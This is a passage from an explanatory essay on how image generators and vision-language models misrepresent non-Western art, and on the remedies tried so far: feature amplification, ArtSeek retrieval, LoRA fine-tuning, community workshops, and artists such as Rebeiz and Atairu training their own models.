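A more informative test could use the Met's helmet mask. Researchers would ask a model what the mask was for, first with only the photograph, then with the short catalogue record, and finally with the museum's essay on Kòmò. If the essay corrected the answer, the model had lacked data, and systems such as ArtSeek, which look up texts about an artwork, might help. If the answer got worse with the record that files a similar mask under furniture, the error came from the catalogue. If the model still called the mask "primitive" after processing the essay, it would be misinterpreting good data by applying the wrong frame.

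## Supplying missing knowledge by retrieval, fine-tuning and workshops

The proposed test with the helmet mask would show whether a vision-language model lacks information or misuses it. How to repair an image generator depends on the same distinction. If the generator has learned nothing about Kòmò masks, someone has to supply texts or pictures. If it has learned about them but still produces a generic mask, a better prompt or a small change inside the model may be enough.

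Sometimes a model's knowledge is only partly missing. Minne Atairu, an artist who grew up in Nigeria, told Bauman (2025), in *Minne Atairu on Shaping Our Own Image*, that Google's Imagen 3 did not recognise braids by name. When she typed "box braids" in capital letters, it tended to draw a grid on the figure's hair. To get a particular style, she had to describe the design instead of naming it. The model could apparently draw something like the braids but had not connected them with the name. A practised user can get around this, but Atairu expects that her own braider would find it frustrating.

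### A milk jug in fifteen languages

Shi and colleagues argue that image generators contain cultural knowledge they don't use. They tested this with CultureBench, a dataset of 7,932 images from 15 regions, each tied to one language, such as Thai, Polish or Arabic. Every image has one caption that names the culture and another that names only the object, such as "silver milk jug". The researchers used the second kind to test whether a request in Turkish for a milk jug produces a Turkish-looking one.

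Two vision-language models judged the generated pictures by assigning each to one of the 15 cultures or to "unrecognisable". The score is the percentage of correct choices, and random guessing would score about 6%. When the prompt named only the object, the generator PEA-Diffusion scored 21.7% and AltDiffusion 23.1%. Naming the culture as well raised the scores to 35.6% and 44.4%, so both generators had learned something that the shorter prompt did not bring out.

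The researchers then looked for the place where the models process culture. The part of a generator that encodes the prompt has many layers, and in each one the network calculates how strongly every word should affect every other, a quantity called attention. Attention between the culture word and the object peaked in layer 16 of PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 of AltDiffusion. (The paper compares this with prompts that have no culture word, but doesn't explain how.) A program called a sparse autoencoder broke the activity in that layer into separate features. Each feature received a score:

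score = how often it responds to culture words × how strongly it responds

A few features stood out for each culture, and they differed between cultures. Switching them off cut PEA-Diffusion's score from 35.6% to 7.7%, close to chance, even though the prompts still named the culture. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features cut it only to 33.0%.

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of using this finding. The first was to amplify the features roughly sevenfold, without retraining the generator. The second was to train a small module in the same layer, much like the adapters for Hindustani and Turkish music.

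| Generator | Object only | Culture named in the prompt | Object only, features amplified | Object only, with trained module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEA-Diffusion | 21.7% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| AltDiffusion | 23.1% | 44.4% | 30.1% | 32.7% |

Adding a word like "Turkish" to the prompt worked about as well as PEA-Diffusion's trained module and better than AltDiffusion. The interventions therefore mainly help people who expect the system to infer their culture from their language and so don't name it.

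The table also suggests that some knowledge is missing. Even when the prompt named the culture, the judges failed to recognise it in more than half of the pictures. The judges did well on real photographs, choosing the right one of four 91.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for human experts. But choosing among 16 labels for a generated picture is harder, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the generators.

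The score is high for any picture that a model can assign to the right country, so a higher score isn't always an improvement. Many jugs in Turkish kitchens could come from anywhere, and an accurate picture of one would count as a failure. Experts removed stereotypes from the reference photographs, but prompt revisions that add snow to pictures of Finland and pyramids to pictures of Egypt would probably still score well. Fifty people also rated the new pictures as closer to the target culture than other systems' pictures, but a stereotype can raise that rating too.

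Shi and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and acknowledge that marginalised cultures are missing from the benchmark. The benchmark's 15 regions all have widely used languages and many pictures online. An explanation that holds for Italy and Japan may not hold for a West African power association, where the knowledge is more likely to be absent.

### Looking things up with ArtSeek

When a model lacks a fact, another program can find it in a text and pass it to the model, which is called retrieval. *ArtSeek* (Fanelli, Vessio and Castellano, 2025) uses retrieval to answer questions about artworks, given only an image and the question. It draws on 8.2 million fragments from the visual-arts pages of English Wikipedia, each made up of a paragraph and any images above it on the page.

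The system stores each fragment as several embeddings rather than one. To compare a question with a fragment, it takes each piece of the question, finds the most similar piece of the fragment and adds up the similarities:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the embedding of one piece of the question and dⱼ is the embedding of one piece of the fragment. A question like "Who is the man on the horse?" is useless for searching without the picture, so the system processes the two together and then keeps only the embeddings of the words, which carry information from the picture. Keeping only these embeddings put the right fragment first in 38.4% of searches, compared with 26.9% when the system kept all of them.

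An answer takes several steps:

1. A classifier estimates the artist, genre, style and medium, and adds tags for the subject.
2. A vision-language model receives the picture, the question and these estimates, and works out what it needs to look up.
3. It writes a search query, with or without the picture.
4. The search compares shortened versions of all the fragments, compares the best 100 in full and returns ten.
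5. The model either searches again or answers.

In one example, the model without retrieval identified a headdress as a hennin, a tall cone worn in the 15th century. With retrieval, it correctly answered that it was a balzo, even though the classifier had named the wrong artist. The classifier's error isn't surprising, because it chooses among 2,501 artists and is right only 29.6% of the time.

Fanelli and colleagues tested ArtSeek on five sets of questions, using another language model to grade each answer from 0 to 2. The table's second column shows how many of the paintings had any page in the collection of fragments.

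| Set of questions | Paintings covered | Model alone | ArtSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtPedia-VQA | 85.8% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| LICNHeldOut | 53.3% | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| AQUA | 10.4% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| ArtCurate-AIC | 10.3% | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| ArtQuest | 8.9% | 0.94 | 0.91 |

ArtSeek improved the answers where Wikipedia covered most of the paintings, but made no clear difference where Wikipedia covered few. The model could give neither the title nor the artist for 180 of the 326 ArtPedia paintings, and retrieval still raised its score on those 180 by 0.20. For these works, ArtSeek seems to have supplied knowledge the model lacked.

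Retrieval can also help with a painting that has no Wikipedia article. Three people scored descriptions of 14 paintings, including four undocumented ones from a gallery in Bitonto, in southern Italy. On those four, ArtSeek scored 1.17 points higher than the model alone on a scale of 0 to 6. Wikipedia may have helped by covering the kinds of saints, costumes and symbols that appear in such paintings. But four paintings is a very small sample, and a work from a tradition whose symbols nobody has written about would not have this advantage.

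Fanelli and colleagues say that ArtSeek may serve non-Western traditions worse because English Wikipedia has a Western slant. They didn't compare traditions directly, but the results by coverage make this likely. Retrieval also often failed when the evidence was available, because the model had not identified what to search for. When the search could use the correct answer, the share of ArtPedia questions with no useful evidence fell from about half to a tenth. The model can find the right saint if it identifies an object as a martyr's palm, but not if it describes it only as "the thing in her left hand". A model that can't recognise a Kòmò mask might never find an essay about Kòmò, even if someone added one.

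When the collection lacks an answer, ArtSeek tends to decline, while the model alone makes one up. The grader gives both responses a zero, though a museum would much prefer the refusal. Retrieval can also make a right answer wrong by bringing in facts about a similar painting. ArtSeek needs fairly little computing power, taking about 12 seconds per answer on one high-end graphics processor, against 6.5 for the model alone. A museum could run it locally and add its own texts. But ArtSeek produces text, and better text changes a generated picture only if the image generator can draw what the text describes.

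### Fine-tuning on a small collection

Teaching a generator a new look requires pictures. Most people who fine-tune one use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of adapter. If W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the new table is

W′ = W + s · BA

where B and A are two narrow tables and s sets how strongly the addition counts. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With B and A only 16 numbers wide, the two together have 96,000, about 1% as many.

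The process usually goes like this:

1. Someone collects pictures and, ideally, gets permission to use them.
2. Someone writes a caption for each, often with a new word that will call up the style later.
3. A program repeats the original training method with these pictures but adjusts only A and B.
4. Users generate test pictures, change s or the captions, and repeat.

If a developer mixes the small collection with a large one, the small one will hardly affect the result unless its pictures count for more. Marks, MacCormack and Li (2026), in *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact*, planned to do this with textiles and Islamic calligraphy from the Victoria and Albert Museum in London. In training, each picture's error is multiplied by a weight:

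total error = w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pictures show textiles. With equal weights, they make up 1% of the training, but giving each one a weight of 50 raises their share to about a third (50,000 out of 149,000).

Marks and colleagues want the museum's patterns to dominate, with other styles as a subtle contrast. They expect that without the extra weight, the model's existing bias towards photorealism and Western art would drown the patterns out. But because each textile now counts as much as 50 other pictures, the model may copy individual pieces instead of learning what they have in common. Arabesques may also appear in pictures where nobody asked for them, which would suit an art project but would be a new kind of flattening in a general system. The model would also learn the shapes of calligraphy without learning to spell, so it could produce false writing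 like the slogans on the Persian carpets.

None of this has produced results yet. Marks and colleagues describe the project in the conditional because the computer scientist who was helping them had to stop. They want to use pictures contributed with permission and to publish the contributors' details as credit. But they would build on a version of Stable Diffusion, so the contributors' consent would cover the new pictures but not the LAION images that model was trained on.

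Fine-tuning also leaves the original model's defaults in place. Linda Dounia Rebeiz, the Senegalese artist who objected to how narrow the documented canon is, trained a LoRA on historical hairstyles from West and Central Africa. According to her undated manifesto, *Making Memory Machines*, the fine-tuned model produced the hairstyles, but mostly on white women. She gives no figures, but LoRA could easily have this effect. If the training teaches only the hair, the rest of the picture still comes from what the original model produces for "woman".

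### More than 1,600 runs in the Beyond Bias workshops

A workshop can bring together people who know what is wrong with a picture and have material to correct it. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops with over 200 participants and 24 organisations. The company Gooey.AI and Goethe-Institut India, a German cultural institute, started the project in March 2025. It began with two roundtables at which institutions from India, Europe and the United States wrote a manifesto on matters such as fair pay and cultural integrity. Participants then collected images, trained LoRAs on the open generator Flux and carried out more than 1,600 generation runs. The software required no technical training, translated Hindi prompts into English and showed how much water and electricity each run used.

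Before fine-tuning, prompts for "Indian art" often produced saturated colours, exotic ornament or spiritual symbols. Prompts for Mughal miniatures, the small, detailed paintings of the Mughal courts, often produced a generic royal scene with a symmetrical palace and decorative clothes. Participants found that these images lacked the dense storytelling and layered symbolism of real miniatures. Images of regional embroidery and folk art tended to merge distinct traditions into a general craft look.

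Afterwards, participants made miniatures of women protesting in New Delhi and riding bicycles. One participant based images and videos on her own embroidery. Others worked with the cave paintings of Lascaux in France, which the unmodified systems had often depicted as generic prehistoric caves. The new pictures were closer to the originals in texture and animal forms.

Prasad and colleagues describe these improvements but don't measure them. They don't report how many runs succeeded, and nobody rated the before and after pictures blind. One of the three authors works for Gooey.AI, which makes the tools. The subjects of the pictures also changed, and an unmodified generator might have drawn a woman on a bicycle too if asked. A fair test would use the same prompts and starting noise with and without the LoRA, then ask painters trained in the tradition to compare the results.

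Likeness to old miniatures would be too narrow a standard for such a test. Mughal court painters never saw a bicycle, yet the cyclists show that people can still use the miniature form for new subjects, while the generic palace only imitates its look. Participants repeatedly pointed out that a picture can get the style right and still miss its social and historical meaning. In the workshops, people supplied that meaning by choosing what to depict.

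At a later workshop in London, participants could decide whether to publish their datasets and let future models learn from them. This gave them more control over training data than most artists get. However, they were still building on a commercial model whose training data they couldn't inspect, and they often raised this limitation.

### Vanished flowers and looted bronzes

Some artists, including Rebeiz, avoid large generators and train a smaller model on a dataset they build themselves. One of the Iranian artists did this with three archives. When Rebeiz asked DALL·E for "buildings in Dakar", it returned squat, decrepit blocks, according to a profile in TIME. Rewording the prompt didn't help, so she turned mainly to GANs, the family of models that includes CycleGAN.

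In *AI tools paint a blurry picture of our current reality* (2023), Rebeiz describes photographing her existing paintings and making many small new ones until she had at least 1,000 pictures to train a model, but the results disappointed her. With 2,000 pictures and longer training, some of the output looked like work she could have painted. She could expand this dataset by painting more, but her next subject was plants that may no longer exist.

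For *Once Upon A Garden*, she set out to collect pictures of extinct and critically endangered plants of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. She began with an international list of endangered species and searched the web, gardens around Dakar, and national and colonial archives. The only record of some plants was a dried specimen on a herbarium page. Most of the species were new to her, and she writes that she grew up seeing less than half the plant species her grandmother had seen.

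Many plants in Rebeiz's series *Once Upon A Garden* had no usable picture, so she had a diffusion model generate pictures from written descriptions, according to her fact sheet for the series. The first GAN, from 2021–2022, was trained on more generated pictures than real ones, and its flowers were hazy and tended to look alike. Rebeiz wanted the haze to show how little anyone had recorded, though a botanist would reject such a dataset.

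Newer generators turned the blurs into crisp, convincing flowers, although the botanical record was as thin as before. The extra detail must have come largely from what those generators had learned about other plants. Rebeiz told Bauman (2024), in *Linda Dounia on Memory Machines*, that the crisp images felt wrong because memory is patchy. She therefore wrote code that covers parts of the flowers with large dots, which also keeps the sharper pictures from looking like better evidence.

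Atairu's *Igùn* addresses a gap in the record of art from the Kingdom of Benin, in what is now Nigeria. In 1897 British forces invaded the kingdom, looted thousands of works and exiled the Oba, the king who commissioned its art. Many artists left the city and took up farming, and few pictures survive of anything made between then and 1914. Atairu trained a GAN called StyleGAN on photographs of looted works in museum collections to imagine what artists might have produced in those 17 years.

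The looting also limited her dataset. According to the Lumen Prize's *Global South Award Winner 2021*, about 700 of the more than 3,000 looted objects are ceremonial heads, and there were too few bronzes to train the model. Atairu added wooden heads for one prototype and pottery heads for another, and worked with community members who understood Benin philosophy. The added heads made training possible but mixed the work of separate hereditary guilds, which confuses style with material, as with Doré's engravings.

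In a text for The Shed, a New York arts centre, Atairu discusses a lost letter cast in bronze, which opponents of British rule sent to the exiled Oba in 1899. Its visual symbols set out plans to restore the monarchy. Nobody knows which symbols it used, or whether it was a relief or a free-standing object. After two days to a week of training, the model can produce plausible shapes for such a letter, but it can't recover the message. Atairu calls her pictures prototypes and says they are not meant to fill the gap in the archive.

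The dataset also favours one possible history. Harvard's metaLAB, which exhibited two of the prototypes, notes that colonial reports mentioned a thriving tourist industry in those years. If carvers and casters were making souvenirs, a model trained on royal heads would be unlikely to generate such objects.

### What each remedy needs and leaves

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can fix | What it leaves |
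|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying features already in a model | Access to the model's inner layers and sample prompts for each culture | A culture that fades when the prompt doesn't name it | Anything the model never learned, and its stereotypes |
| Retrieval | Written sources, permission if they are private, and a model that can recognise what to look up | Missing facts in answers and descriptions | Undocumented traditions, and whatever a generator can't draw |
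| Fine-tuning a large generator | Captioned pictures, their owners' consent and modest computing | A particular style, object or technique | The generator's other defaults, and the lack of consent for its original data |
| Training a small model on one's own collection | Usually 1,000 or more similar pictures, consent and days of computing | Control over the source material | Gaps in the collection, and every subject outside it |

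It makes sense to try a more detailed prompt before collecting anything, since this takes the least effort. A user can name the culture and describe the object in detail. If the picture improves, the generator had learned more than the first prompt showed. If it doesn't, someone has to find texts or pictures, and the people they belong to may refuse to share them, as some would with the contents of a restricted archive.

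Workshops can help with any of these remedies, because somebody has to write captions, spot errors and decide what may be shared. They also take the most unpaid time from the people existing systems serve worst. Rebeiz thinks groups can lower costs by collecting data and training models together, but that reduces computing costs more than the hours of work.

A custom model mainly serves the people who make it and those they share it with. Someone who asks a mass-market generator for "Indian art" will get the same result as before the workshops. OOA Gallery's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an essay on artists including Rebeiz and Atairu, points out that artists' work can change which images circulate without changing a commercial model. Atairu argues that communities should design their own tools rather than wait for Google. Such a tool would help her braider only if someone built it, maintained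 it and made it as easy to use as the big companies' products.

The companies could make some of these changes to their own defaults by adjusting a model's inner layers, rewriting its prompt-revision instructions or licensing a workshop's dataset with the participants' agreement. Publishing such a dataset doesn't oblige a company to use it, and the gallery's essay found no guarantee that a company using it would inform, credit or pay the artists.
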